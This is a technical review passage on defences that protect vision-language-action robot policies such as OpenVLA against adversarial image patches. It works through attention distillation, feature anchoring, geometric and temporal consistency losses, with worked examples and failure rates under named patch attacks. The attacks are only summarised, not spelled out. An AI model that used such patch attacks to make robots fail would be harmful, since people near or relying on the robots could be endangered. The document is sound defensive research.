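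The strength of the signal in SARF also depends on two details that Zhang and colleagues don't specify: the temperature and the type of attention values used. They write the distribution as $\text{Softmax}(A/\tau)$, where a small temperature $\tau$ sharpens the distribution and a large one flattens it. They don't give the value of $\tau$ or say whether $A$ holds the raw attention scores or the weights that the policy has already normalised. With raw scores and $\tau=1$, the formula gives ordinary attention, and the divergence is the 0.42 nats of the example. With normalised weights, the formula applies a second softmax. At $\tau=1$ this turns the teacher's map into about (0.30, 0.30, 0.20, 0.20) and the student's into (0.19, 0.19, 0.18, 0.44), and the divergence falls to about 0.04 nats.

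With OpenVLA's 256 image tokens, a second softmax would remove almost all the difference between attention maps. Two maps that put all their weight on different tokens differ by 0.69 nats before it and only 0.0016 after it, because a weight of 1 becomes about 0.011 and a weight of 0 becomes about 0.004. A small enough temperature $\tau$ could restore the contrast. The paper uses $A$ for attention weights elsewhere, which suggests that the loss does apply a second softmax. But dropping the attention loss raised SARF's failure rate on the Spatial suite from 17.0 to 87.5 per cent, and such a weak signal could hardly have had that effect. The training more likely used raw scores or a low temperature. Yin and Zhang avoid the ambiguity by writing the loss directly in terms of attention distributions.

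If $A$ holds raw scores, a softmax over the image tokens alone also hides any shift of attention from the image to the prompt. For example, if the teacher puts 80 per cent of its attention on the image and the patched student puts 40 per cent, spread in the same proportions, the loss is zero even though the student attends to the image half as much.

### Moving attention inside a frozen language model

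Retraining the encoder changes the image tokens, so the frozen language model computes different keys from them. If an action position has the query (2, 1) and the patch's token has the key (2, 1), the score before dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, as for the captured head. If the retrained encoder produces a token whose key is (1, −2), the score drops to 0 and the patch's weight returns to 0.06. The queries also change after the first layer, because by then the action positions have taken in content from the image tokens.

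The training signal still reaches the encoder when the language model is frozen. Backpropagation calculates how the loss depends on each layer's output, working back from the attention maps through the frozen layers to the encoder. The program leaves the frozen layers' weights unchanged.

The encoder gives only coarse control over attention because the same 256 image tokens feed all 1,024 heads. A change that lowers the patch's score in one head may raise it in another. The attention loss also leaves much about each token undetermined. With seven action positions and 32 heads, a layer assigns 224 attention weights to each image token, but the token consists of 4,096 numbers. Within one layer, many different tokens would therefore receive the same weights and still contribute different value vectors. Feature anchoring limits this variation by keeping the direction of the student's features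 close to the teacher's.

The defended policy differs from the original only in the values of its encoder's weights, so it runs at the same speed. Yin and Zhang contrast this with defences that clean up or mask each image before the policy sees it. OpenVLA takes about 167 milliseconds per movement, so a clean-up module that took another 50 milliseconds would reduce its rate from about 6 movements a second to 4.6. SARF and APFT add computation only during training, where each step runs two copies of a policy with 7 billion parameters.

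### A relevance mask instead of a teacher

A teacher's map is a good target only if the teacher attends to the right things. In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) doubt that ordinary fine-tuned policies do. Their method, AFP, takes its target from a separate small network that marks the robot, the objects in the task and other relevant regions. To make its training data, annotators clicked on the relevant objects in a few frames of each recording, and software extended the marks to the remaining frames.

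The policy then learns from its demonstrations as usual, with an additional loss for attention. Sun and colleagues average the policy's attention to each image token over layers, heads and query positions to get $\bar a_i$, and average the mask over the same square to get $w_i$. After rescaling both to sum to one, the loss is the squared distance between them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AFP}}=\sum_i\left(\frac{\bar a_i}{\sum_j \bar a_j}-\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}\right)^2$$

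This target is cruder than a teacher's map because it ignores any differences in what the heads do and distributes attention roughly by area. If the visible arm covers 40 squares and the cup covers 4, all fully marked, the target assigns the arm ten times as much attention as the cup. But the target does not depend on where the policy already attends, and Sun and colleagues could use it with π0.5, a successor to π0. Their averaged map includes more than the action positions, but their work shows that attention supervision is possible for this family of policies, on which SARF and APFT have not been tried.

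Attention and action can make conflicting demands on the weights. Let $g_{\text{act}}$ be the gradient of the action loss and $g_{\text{AFP}}$ that of the attention loss. When their dot product is negative, a step that improves attention would make the actions worse, and Sun and colleagues remove the conflicting part:

$$g_{\text{AFP}}'=g_{\text{AFP}}-\frac{g_{\text{AFP}}\cdot g_{\text{act}}}{\|g_{\text{act}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{act}}$$

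For example, if $g_{\text{act}}=(1,0)$ and $g_{\text{AFP}}=(-1,1)$, the dot product is −1 and the corrected attention gradient is (0, 1), which no longer opposes the action gradient. Without this correction, the total loss rose sharply partway through training.

The correction was necessary in 11,152 of 20,000 steps, or 56 per cent. Sun and colleagues conclude that conflict is common, but two unrelated gradients would also conflict about half the time. Sun and colleagues also report strong fluctuations early in training and values close to zero later, which suggests that improving attention and improving actions were nearly independent goals for much of training. SARF and APFT have no action loss, so such a conflict can't be observed in their training.

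Sun and colleagues tested AFP on eight simulated tasks from the MimicGen benchmark with four policies, including SmolVLA, a compact VLA policy, and Motus, which builds on a model trained to predict how scenes change. They ran each policy in scenes like those in its training data and in scenes with three to five irrelevant objects added. The table gives average failure rates in per cent, converted from the success rates they reported.

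| Policy | Familiar scenes, ordinary fine-tuning | Familiar scenes, AFP | Added objects, ordinary fine-tuning | Added objects, AFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 39 | 35 | 73 | 50 |
| SmolVLA | 22 | 18 | 66 | 36 |
| π0.5 | 17 | 12 | 59 | 29 |
| Motus | 14 | 11 | 47 | 21 |

AFP helped every policy, and by far the most in cluttered scenes. On a real arm, π0.5 attempted five tasks 30 times each, and AFP reduced its failure rate with unfamiliar distractors from 73 to 47 per cent. In familiar scenes the rate fell from 40 to 31 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance with 150 attempts per method. Supervising attention therefore helps against ordinary clutter, but none of the distractors was an adversarial patch, so these results don't show whether a mask would withstand an attacker.

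The attention measurements are harder to reconcile with the idea that attention controls success. Sun and colleagues scored the overlap between π0.5's attention and hand-drawn masks, with 1 as a perfect match. After ordinary fine-tuning, the overlap was 0.170 in familiar scenes and 0.159 with added objects, but the failure rate rose from 17 to 59 per cent. A second measure, the distance attention would have to move to match the mask, was slightly better with the added objects. With AFP, the overlap was 0.934 and 0.916, as expected since the loss trains almost exactly this quantity, but failures still rose from 12 to 29 per cent. Within each training method, then, the added objects caused most of the extra failures without changing attention much.

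The low overlap after ordinary fine-tuning also raises the question of where policies trained with SARF and APFT learn to attend. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in OpenVLA, whose attention maps spread over the background and irrelevant objects. If the teacher in SARF does the same, the student learns to put much of its attention in places a person would call irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues' heatmaps show a better-focused policy, but they come from a few moments of one run, and the two groups fine-tuned OpenVLA on different tasks. In either case, π0.5 succeeded on 83 per cent of familiar attempts with an overlap of 0.17, so a policy can work well without attending where a person expects.

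### Attention weighted by its effect on the output

Feng, Wu and colleagues, in *Stabilizing Cross-Modal Bidirectional Attribution*, argue that the features a model attends to are not necessarily the ones that decide its output. Their method, CBA-FAPT, defends CLIP against faint pixel changes by aligning a map that combines three quantities at each image location $i$:

$$A_i=\lambda_i\sum_c w_c\,v_{ic}$$

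Here $\lambda_i$ measures how well the location's key matches the query. Feng and colleagues use cosine similarity because CLIP's softmax weights concentrate on too few locations. The term $v_{ic}$ is channel $c$ of the value vector, and $w_c$ is the gradient of the match score with respect to that channel of the attention output. A location gets a large value only if the model attends to it and its content shifts the score.

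This map can reveal damage that plain attention maps miss. Suppose $\lambda_i=0.5$ and $w=(1,-1)$. With the value vector (2, 0), the location contributes 1 in favour of the matching label. If an attack changes the value vector to (0, 2) and nothing else, the contribution becomes −1. The attention has not changed, so a loss like the one in SARF would be zero, while the loss in CBA-FAPT would reflect the reversal.

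The measured gains are modest. Feng and colleagues kept CLIP frozen and trained a few added prompt vectors on some of the classes in 11 datasets, then tested on both those classes and the remaining ones. The table shows percentage accuracy under attack as they added losses one at a time.

| Losses in training | Classes seen in training | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on attacked images | 30.69 | 20.25 |
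| + loss on clean images | 35.72 | 23.38 |
| + alignment of the image map | 36.45 | 24.17 |
| + alignment of the text map | 38.22 | 25.44 |

The two alignment losses together added 2.5 points on familiar classes and 2.1 on new ones, less than the ordinary loss on clean images, which added 5.0 and 3.1. In a separate test, Feng and colleagues trained on one dataset and measured accuracy under attack across all 11 datasets. CBA-FAPT reached 24.69 per cent, and the best earlier method reached 24.23. They did not align plain attention in the same set-up, so their results do not show how much the gradients and value vectors contribute.

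An equivalent for OpenVLA could use the gradient of an action token's score instead of CLIP's match score. Training would take more computation, because the program would have to differentiate a map that already contains gradients. Zagoruyko and Komodakis tried a purely gradient-based map in 2016 and estimated that it added about one backward pass. Their gradient map reduced a small network's error from 13.5 to 12.1 per cent, while the activation map reduced it to 11.2. But their student did not face an attacker, so the comparison may not hold for a defence.

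## Keeping the image features stable alongside attention

A policy can attend to the right squares of the image and still receive corrupted content from them, so SARF and APFT also train the student's image features to stay close to the teacher's. An earlier defence of OpenVLA, which Xu and colleagues published with their EDPA attack, worked only on the features. The SARF and APFT papers both present attention distillation as an improvement on that defence.

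### Adversarial fine-tuning of the image encoder

Xu and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original image encoder, $E_0$, and train another copy, $E$. For a clean image $x$ and its patched version $x'$, training minimises

$$\alpha\,\|E(x)-E_0(x)\|_2^2+(1-\alpha)\,\|E(x')-E_0(x)\|_2^2$$

averaged over the training images. The part with $E(x)$ keeps clean features near their original values, and the part with $E(x')$ pulls patched features towards the features of the same image without the patch. Xu and colleagues gave the two parts equal weight, with $\alpha=0.5$. Both measure the distance to the frozen encoder. If the loss only compared $E(x)$ with $E(x')$, an encoder that produced the same features for every image would score perfectly.

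Xu and colleagues count the projector as part of the encoder, so the loss compares the image tokens that enter the language model. If the loss reached zero, which never happens in practice, the frozen language model would receive the original clean tokens and therefore produce the original attention and actions.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) had used nearly the same loss in *Robust CLIP* to protect CLIP against faint pixel changes. Their method, FARE, penalises the largest squared distance in feature space that any small enough change to the image can cause. It needs no separate term for clean images, because the changes it covers include leaving the image as it is. Xu and colleagues had to add that term because a patch always replaces some of the image.

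FARE works on models that use CLIP's features, and those models don't need to be retrained. With the original encoder, LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, averaged 76.2 on clean images across four captioning and question-answering tasks, but only 1.0 under attack. With the more robust of two FARE encoders, it averaged 65.0 on clean images and 26.3 under attack.

For training data, Xu and colleagues pasted EDPA patches into images from LIBERO. They used every intermediate version of the patch, from random noise to a strong attack, and restarted the patch from noise at regular intervals so that the encoder would not adapt to a single pattern. The table shows OpenVLA's failure rates in per cent. Each suite's rate comes from 1,500 attempts, and the averages are calculated from these rates.

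| Patch | Average before | Average after | Spatial, after | Object, after | Goal, after | Long, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 26.8 | 17.9 | 17.3 | 22.8 | 49.0 |
| Random | 46.7 | 27.2 | 19.4 | 16.0 | 23.0 | 50.2 |
| UADA | 97.4 | 78.3 | 65.4 | 58.8 | 91.6 | 97.4 |
| UPA | 97.4 | 61.4 | 46.6 | 43.9 | 68.3 | 86.7 |
| EDPA | 100.0 | 65.8 | 39.4 | 58.6 | 73.9 | 91.2 |

(Yin and Zhang's reprint of these results contains several figures that belong to other conditions.)

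Fine-tuning removed almost all the harm from random patterns and part of the harm from optimised ones. It also helped against attacks absent from training, cutting the failure rate under UPA by 36 points, slightly more than under EDPA. But on the Long suite the optimised patches still made the policy fail at least 86 per cent of the time. The average clean failure rate rose only slightly, but failures rose by about 4 points on Spatial and 5 on Object, and fell by 4 on Goal.

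UADA remained the most damaging attack on average, possibly because the loss penalises feature errors only by their size, while UADA optimises its patch through the whole policy and can exploit whichever remaining errors change the action most.

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) object in *RECLAIM* that the method needs patched training images and new weights before the robot can be deployed. Xu and colleagues themselves warn that a patch may cover an important object during training, as it may in attention distillation, and that this could make the encoder worse.

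### Feature anchoring

SARF and APFT use the same feature anchoring loss, which is one minus the mean cosine similarity between the student's and the teacher's tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}}=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{z_i^S\cdot z_i^T}{\|z_i^S\|\,\|z_i^T\|}$$

Here $N$ is the number of image tokens, $z_i^S$ is the student's feature vector for square $i$ of the patched image, and $z_i^T$ is the teacher's vector for the same square of the clean image. The cosine depends only on the angle between the vectors. If the teacher's vector is (3, 4), a student vector of (4, −3) is at right angles to it, so its term in the average is 1. A student vector of (6, 8) points the same way as the teacher's, so its term is 0, even though the squared distance between them is 25.

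Schlarmann and colleagues warn against leaving feature length free in this way. They criticise TeCoA, an earlier defence of CLIP, partly because its loss used cosine similarity, which ignores length. Training could therefore stretch or shrink the features arbitrarily and harm models that use them at their original length. LLaVA's clean score was 55.2 with TeCoA and 65.0 with FARE, but TeCoA also trained on a fixed set of class labels, which may account for much of the gap.

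How much length matters in OpenVLA depends on which vectors the loss compares, and neither Zhang and colleagues nor Yin and Zhang specify this. If the loss compares the encoder's outputs before the projector, a change in length passes through a small nonlinear network and can also change the token's direction. If it compares the projected tokens, a change in length has a milder effect. Llama 2 rescales each vector before computing queries, keys and values, so a longer token gets the same attention in the first layer. But each layer then adds its output to the unscaled vector, and the same addition changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

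Xu and colleagues' loss compares the images token by token, as feature anchoring does, although Zhang and colleagues criticise the method for aligning "global" representations. Both losses give every square the same weight, so four squares that cover a cup make up 4 of the 256 terms in the anchoring loss, or 1.6 per cent. Feature anchoring is therefore close to the patched-image part of Xu and colleagues' objective, except that it compares the direction of the features instead of the distance between them. The published objectives of SARF and APFT have no clean-image part, so the student trains only on patched images. Most of each image is still unpatched, which may be enough to keep clean performance stable.

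### Geometric consistency

The other feature loss gives more weight to the squares that matter for the task. It compares relations between tokens. For every pair of squares $i$ and $j$, the program computes the cosine similarity $G_{ij}$ of their features, once for the teacher and once for the student, and penalises the difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{geo}}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}\,(G^S_{ij}-G^T_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}+\epsilon}$$

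The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The mask $M_{ij}$ comes from the teacher's text-to-image attention, which is the set of attention weights from the instruction's words to the image tokens. In SARF, the importance $m_i$ of a square is the largest weight it receives from any word, and $M_{ij}=(m_im_j)^2$. APFT computes a similar mask for each image in its sequence.

For example, suppose an image has only three tokens: a cup with importance 0.5, a gripper with 0.4 and a piece of tabletop with 0.1. The table shows each pair's mask weight and the loss when the student gets only that pair's similarity wrong, by 0.5.

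| Pair | Mask weight | Loss from an error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cup and gripper | 0.0400 | 0.113 |
| Cup and table | 0.0025 | 0.007 |
| Gripper and table | 0.0016 | 0.005 |

An error between the cup and the gripper adds 16 times as much to the loss as the same error between the cup and the table. Without the square in the mask, it would add only 4 times as much. The sum also includes pairs of a token with itself. Their similarity is always 1, so they never add an error, but here they make up half of the total mask weight, which halves the loss from every other pair.

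In a full image, the mask can concentrate the loss on a few squares. If 8 of the 256 squares are ten times as important as the others, pairs among those 8 account for 58 per cent of the mask weight, while the same squares make up 3 per cent of the anchoring loss.

Geometric consistency can't keep the features themselves fixed. Suppose the teacher's vectors for the cup and the gripper are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the student's are (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Both vectors have rotated by 90 degrees, so the similarity between them is still 0 and the geometric loss is zero. The anchoring loss is 1 because each vector is perpendicular to its original, and the language model would receive completely different content.

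*DINOv3* (2025), a paper on a successor to one of OpenVLA's two image encoders, describes the same freedom as an advantage. During long training runs, the encoder's features for individual squares became less consistent with one another. To remedy this, Gram anchoring matched all pairwise similarities to those of an earlier version of the encoder while leaving the features free to move. This freedom suits an encoder that is still learning. In SARF and APFT, however, the frozen language model learned to use features in their original directions, so the geometric loss needs to be combined with feature anchoring.

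Preserving similarities does not necessarily preserve other properties either. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) reports mixed effects of Gram anchoring. In a smaller encoder, one version made it much easier to match the same point across images but had little consistent effect on how well appearance could be recovered from the features. In a larger encoder, it improved the recovery of appearance in deep layers but did not reliably help with matching. These encoders were not under attack, but the limitation also applies to the formula in SARF and APFT. That formula compares squares only within a single image, while a robot also has to recognise the cup as the same cup after the arm has moved.

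### Why the results can't be credited to attention alone

Attention distillation constrains how much weight the policy gives each token, while the feature losses have to preserve the information in those tokens. Adding an attention loss to the feature losses is useful only because feature matching is imperfect.

A small feature error can cause a large shift in attention. Suppose, for simplicity, that each token serves as its own key. If the teacher's token is (1, 0) and an action position has the query (2, 30), the score is 2. A student token of (0.99, 0.14) has a cosine similarity of about 0.99 to the teacher's, so it adds only about 0.01 to the sum that feature anchoring averages. But its score is 6.2, which multiplies its term in the softmax by about 65. Attention distillation would penalise this error heavily but largely disregard an equally large error that left the scores unchanged.

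Zhang and colleagues compare SARF with the earlier defence and conclude that stabilising a policy's attention is far more effective than broadly aligning its representations. But SARF does both, so its much lower failure rates could come from attention distillation, from the extra weight on relevant squares, or from the combination. APFT also trains on patches from VASA, whereas Xu and colleagues used EDPA, so the training data differ as well as the losses. Removing either attention distillation or feature anchoring weakened both defences, and Yin and Zhang write that protecting attention is insufficient without stable features.

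### Mistakes inherited from the teacher

Zhang and colleagues call the teacher's mask a "stable reference" because it comes from the clean image. A mask computed from the patched image could mark the patch as relevant, since, as Zhu and colleagues point out, the gripper and the object attract strong attention just as a patch does. Using the clean image avoids this problem, but the mask may still be wrong, because in SARF a single word, even "the", is enough to give a square high importance.

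The words that name an object often give it little attention. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) measures, in four policies, how much attention these words give to the image squares the object occupies. Only π0.5 averaged well above the mean for the whole image. Its attention to the named object was 6.38 times that mean when the experimenters moved objects to new places, but fell to 1.30 times when the instruction named another object. In π0, attention to the requested object stayed below the image mean in scenes where only the request changed.

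The mask would magnify such differences, because a pair's weight grows with the square of each token's importance. If an object had 6.38 times the average importance, its pairs would get about 41 times the weight of an average token's pairs, and if it had half the average importance, they would get a quarter of that token's weight. Another word in the instruction might still mark the object, but the method doesn't check whether one does.

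*Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) describes episodes in which attention from the word for the target started on the right object but drifted to a similar one partway through the task. In other episodes, attention stayed on the target but the robot still acted on the wrong object, so even a correct mask does not prove that the teacher would act correctly.

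In the three-token example, suppose the teacher attends to the wrong cup, giving it an importance of 0.5 and the cup the robot should pick up only 0.1. The loss then protects the gripper's relation to the wrong cup 25 times as strongly as its relation to the right one. Feature anchoring limits the damage because it treats both cups equally. But it still ties the student to the teacher's features, and Yin and Zhang acknowledge that this might reduce the policy's ability to handle new surroundings or unusual objects.

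The choice of teacher also affects the risk. In Shi and colleagues' maps, OpenVLA's action-to-image attention was diffuse or on the background before fine-tuning, and moved to the robot and the objects afterwards. They also measured how much the 10% of squares with the most attention overlapped with the target's true position, taken from the simulator. The same measurement on text-to-image attention would show how often the teacher's mask misses the target, but neither defence paper reports it.

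## Keeping attention consistent from one time step to the next

Attention distillation, feature anchoring and geometric consistency all compare the student with the teacher one image at a time. Yin and Zhang added a fourth loss to APFT because they saw attention stay on the patch through a whole attempt, which they call "attention stickiness". In their heatmaps of the undefended OpenVLA, attention concentrates on the patch at the first step and is still there at the end. The arm either stalls or moves off course.

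OpenVLA keeps no record of earlier images, so attention at one step does not carry over into the next. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Efficient and Robust Manipulation via Multi-Frame Vision-Language-Action Modeling* that most VLA policies likewise treat each action as an independent decision. The stickiness arises because the patch stays in view and captures attention again at every step. If the arm stalls, successive images also become almost identical. A defence that prevented capture in every image would therefore end the stickiness too, so a loss on the change between images can only help where the other losses fail to prevent capture.

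### The temporal attention consistency loss

APFT trains on windows of $K=4$ consecutive images from clean recordings. Within each window, the temporal attention consistency loss compares how the teacher's and the student's attention changes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tac}}=\frac{1}{(K-1)H\,|\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_{t=2}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}\left\|\omega_t\odot\left(\Delta P^{S}_{t,h,q}-\Delta P^{T}_{t,h,q}\right)\right\|_2^2$$

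As in attention distillation, $P^{T}$ and $P^{S}$ are the teacher's and the student's attention distributions, here at step $t$, in head $h$ and for action position $q$. The change since the previous step, $\Delta P_t=P_t-P_{t-1}$, is positive for tokens that gained attention and negative for tokens that lost it. The vector $\omega_t$ weights each token, $\odot$ multiplies token by token, and $\|\cdot\|_2^2$ sums the squared results. The fraction in front averages over the three transitions in a window, the $H$ heads and the action positions in $\mathcal{Q}$.

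The loss rewards matching the teacher's changes in attention, not steadiness in itself. If the teacher's attention moves from the gripper to a cup, the student's has to make the same move at the same step.

The training windows are short compared with a full attempt at a task. OpenVLA makes about six movements a second, so three transitions take about half a second. Zhu and colleagues allow between 220 and 520 steps for an attempt, depending on the LIBERO suite, so a window covers at most 2 per cent of the longest permitted attempt.

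### A blind spot for constant errors

Two cases with three tokens, all with a weight of 1, show what the loss detects. In each case, the student attends mostly to the patch at both steps. The teacher's attention stays on the gripper in the first case and moves to the target object in the second.

| Token | Student, both steps | Teacher, step 1 | Teacher, step 2, if still | Teacher, step 2, if moving |
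|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Target object | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Patch location | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If the teacher's attention stays still, neither distribution changes, so the temporal loss is zero even though the student is attending to the wrong place. The attention distillation loss for this error would be 0.39 nats per step. If the teacher's attention moves, it changes by (−0.7, 0.7, 0) while the student's stays the same, so the temporal loss is 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98.

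Even in the second case, the loss affects attention on the patch only indirectly. The patch's share is constant in both copies, so it adds nothing to the sum. The student can reduce the loss to 0.72 by moving the remaining tenth of its attention from the gripper to the target. To reduce it further, the student must take some attention off the patch. But a student that kept 0.3 on the patch at both steps and moved the other 0.7 from the gripper to the target would have a temporal loss of zero, even though it had three times as much attention on the patch as the teacher.

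The general rule follows from writing the student's error at step $t$ as $e_t=P^S_t-P^T_t$. The difference between the two changes is then

$$\Delta P^S_t-\Delta P^T_t=e_t-e_{t-1}$$

so the loss penalises a change in the error and ignores any part of the error that stays constant. A patch that holds the student's attention produces a nearly constant error whenever the teacher's attention is still, and over half a second it may often be nearly still. *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, a study of what VLA policies compute internally, offers indirect support. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that the sets of active internal features at neighbouring steps had an overlap of 0.61 to 0.71, against 0.12 to 0.18 for random pairs of steps. The temporal loss is therefore weakest against the steady fixation that motivated it.

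The loss is also redundant if attention distillation fully succeeds. When the student matches the teacher at every step, every $e_t$ is zero, and so is the temporal loss. With equal token weights, an imperfect match still limits it:

$$\|e_t-e_{t-1}\|_2^2\le 2\|e_t\|_2^2+2\|e_{t-1}\|_2^2$$

Reducing the error at each step therefore lowers the maximum possible temporal loss. The temporal loss adds no new target for the student's attention and can only change which of the remaining errors are penalised most.

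Suppose two students have errors of the same size $r$ at every step. One always gives the gripper slightly too little attention, so its error is constant and its temporal loss is zero. The other alternates between too little and too much, so its error changes sign at each step and its temporal loss is $4r^2$. Training would correct the second student first, which makes the temporal loss better suited to attention "jitter" than to stickiness. That could be useful, since Zhang and colleagues suspect that SARF's remaining failures on the Long suite come from small jitter that compounds over many steps.

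### Token weights, patch placement and recorded windows

Yin and Zhang describe $\omega_t$ as guided by the teacher and emphasising the regions relevant to behaviour. They give its temperature, 0.5, but no formula. If the weights follow the teacher's attention on the clean image, the patch's location will usually get a low weight, because the clean image shows only empty table there.

Suppose the student matches the teacher at step 1 and the patch captures its attention at step 2, while the teacher's attention stays on the gripper. With equal weights, the loss is about 1.21, and the patch token contributes 53 per cent of it. If $\omega_t$ equals the teacher's attention, the loss drops to 0.37 and the patch token contributes less than 2 per cent. The loss still reflects the capture because most of the attention the patch gains comes from the gripper. If that attention came from the empty table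 instead, the loss would hardly change, even though the patch's content would then have more influence on the action.

The loss's effect on patch fixation also depends on whether the pasted patch stays in the same position across the four images, which Yin and Zhang do not specify. If it does, a student whose attention is captured by the patch makes the constant error that the loss misses. If the patch moves at random from image to image, the student's attention moves with it, and shifting 0.85 of the attention from one square to another produces a loss of about 1.4 even when the teacher's attention stays still. Training would then penalise patch fixation much more strongly, but the patch would be moving in a way that a sheet of paper lying on a table never would.

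A more basic limitation is that the windows come from recordings. The second image shows the arm where the recorded movement took it, regardless of which movement the student would have chosen after the first image. When the defended policy controls a robot, its own small errors move the arm to positions that the recordings may not contain, and the loss has never compared the two copies there.

*ChunkFlow* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) prepares a policy for its own errors by training it to continue from an imperfect history of its recent actions, which it receives as an input. The training adds noise to those actions, sometimes replaces them with zeros, and mixes in the policy's own predictions. APFT could do something similar by letting the student control a simulated robot with the patch in view and rendering each scene again without the patch for the teacher. The teacher might be a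 poor guide in some of those scenes, since it also learned from demonstrations that rarely go wrong.

### The measured contribution

Yin and Zhang trained APFT with and without the temporal loss and attacked each version with a new patch optimised against it. The average failure rate over the four LIBERO suites was 28.6 per cent (±1.8) without the loss and 25.9 per cent (±1.1) with it. This 2.7-point difference was the smallest effect of any of the four losses. On clean images the loss made almost no difference, with failure rates of 23.5 per cent without it and 23.3 per cent with it.

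Yin and Zhang describe the ± values as standard errors over three runs. The standard error of the gap is then $\sqrt{1.8^2+1.1^2}$, or about 2.1 points, and the gap is 1.3 times that. If the loss had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in five. Zhang and colleagues report many of the same ± values as standard deviations. If that label is right, and there were three runs, the gap is about 2.2 standard errors, which is stronger evidence but still weak with so few runs.

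The result without the temporal loss also matches SARF's averages on clean images, under random patches and under attack. SARF lacks only the temporal loss, so Yin and Zhang may have taken this row of their ablation from the SARF experiments. If so, the two papers' results by suite show where the gap arises. The table gives failure rates in per cent.

| Suite | SARF, clean | SARF, attacked | APFT, clean | APFT, attacked |
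|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.4 | 17.0 | 14.3 | 15.6 |
| Object | 11.8 | 14.2 | 11.7 | 12.8 |
| Goal | 21.0 | 26.5 | 20.9 | 23.6 |
| Long | 46.6 | 56.8 | 46.3 | 51.4 |

APFT failed less often in every suite and roughly halved the extra failures that the patch caused. The largest gap, 5.4 points, is on Long, where a loss that penalises jitter should help most, but Long also had the most failures left to remove. If the published margins for the suites are independent standard errors, the average gap is 2.3 standard errors. If the four suites' errors are positively correlated within a run, 1.3 is more realistic.

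This comparison may not isolate the effect of the temporal loss. Zhang and colleagues attacked SARF with AGSD patches, while Yin and Zhang attacked APFT with VASA patches. VASA's extra smoothness penalty could make its patches slightly weaker. Against UADA, UPA and EDPA, the attacks used in both papers, APFT's average advantage was only 1.3 to 1.8 points. The temporal loss may well have a small benefit, but these experiments do not establish it.

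They also do not show that steadier attention caused the improvement. Yin and Zhang attribute the reduced fixation on the patch to the temporal loss, but their evidence is heatmaps that compare APFT with the undefended policy at selected moments. A better test would measure how much $e_t$ fluctuates over whole attempts with and without the temporal loss.

### Temporal consistency in other robot policies

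Other researchers have made robot policies more consistent over time, mostly to smooth movement or speed up computation. Their methods keep different things constant, and some of their results show that more consistency can make a policy worse.

*Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a policy that learns to attend where a person would look. A separate model predicts the person's gaze from a short sequence of images, so the target attention map reflects the course of the action as well as the current view. In *AVA-VLA* (2025), the policy's attention depends on a recurrent state, a summary that the policy updates and passes on at every step. Errors in such a policy's attention could persist, because the summary can carry them forward. In long tasks, small errors did accumulate in the summary until the policy's estimate of an object's position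 was wrong.

Other methods reuse image features. *TTF-VLA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines image tokens from earlier and current images, using pixel differences and attention to decide which squares need fresh tokens. This raised average success on LIBERO from 68.4 to 72.4 per cent without training. *Reducing Temporal Redundancy for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Inference* (2026) presents a similar method that saves computation by recomputing only the tokens whose keys have changed most. Neither method would remove the effect of a patch that was in view from the start. A patch that doesn't move looks the same in every image, so its old tokens would be as corrupted as its new ones.

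Li and colleagues' policy, CronusVLA, chooses its actions using features from the current image and stored features from up to six past images. They argue that earlier images can compensate for a corrupted one. This should help against intermittent disturbances, which their benchmark includes alongside constant ones. A printed patch is constant, so it would corrupt the stored features as well.

*HAMLET* (2025) has nearly the opposite aim. Its training loss pulls together the features of altered copies of the same image and pushes apart those of different time steps, so that the policy can tell the steps apart. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* suggests why this could matter. It trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a policy's internal activations as a small set of active features, to give neighbouring steps similar codes. The similarity reached 0.997, where 1 is a perfect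 match, but the policy completed fewer tasks. Making steps alike may erase information about how far the task has progressed. APFT's temporal loss largely avoids this because its target is the teacher's change between steps, which can be large.

For actions, Yang and colleagues address policies that output a chunk of several movements at once. Successive chunks often disagree about the same moment, which makes the arm jerk where one chunk takes over from another. They penalise that disagreement, along with two measures of roughness within a chunk:

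$$\lambda_1\sum_t\|a_t-a_{t-1}\|_1+\lambda_2\sum_t\|a_t-2a_{t-1}+a_{t-2}\|_2^2$$

The first sum grows with any change between successive actions $a_{t-1}$ and $a_t$, while the second grows only when the size or direction of that change varies from step to step. For a one-dimensional action that takes the values 1, 2, 3, the second sum is zero, while for 1, 3, 1 it is 16. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of each penalty.

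On LIBERO's long tasks, Yang and colleagues compared this training with Real-Time Chunking, which smooths actions only while the robot runs, by steering each new chunk towards agreement with the previous one (*Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies*, 2026). Real-Time Chunking reduced the average jump between π0.5's chunks from 0.167 to 0.115, but success fell from 92.6 to 83.7 per cent, so smoother output did not by itself mean better control. Yang and colleagues' own policy had even smaller jumps, averaging 0.082, and succeeded on 93.4 per cent of attempts. *ACG* (2025) similarly warns that averaging neighbouring actions distorts what the policy learned. *SmoothVLA* (2026) trains for smoothness by adding a reward for low jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) to the reward for completing the task.

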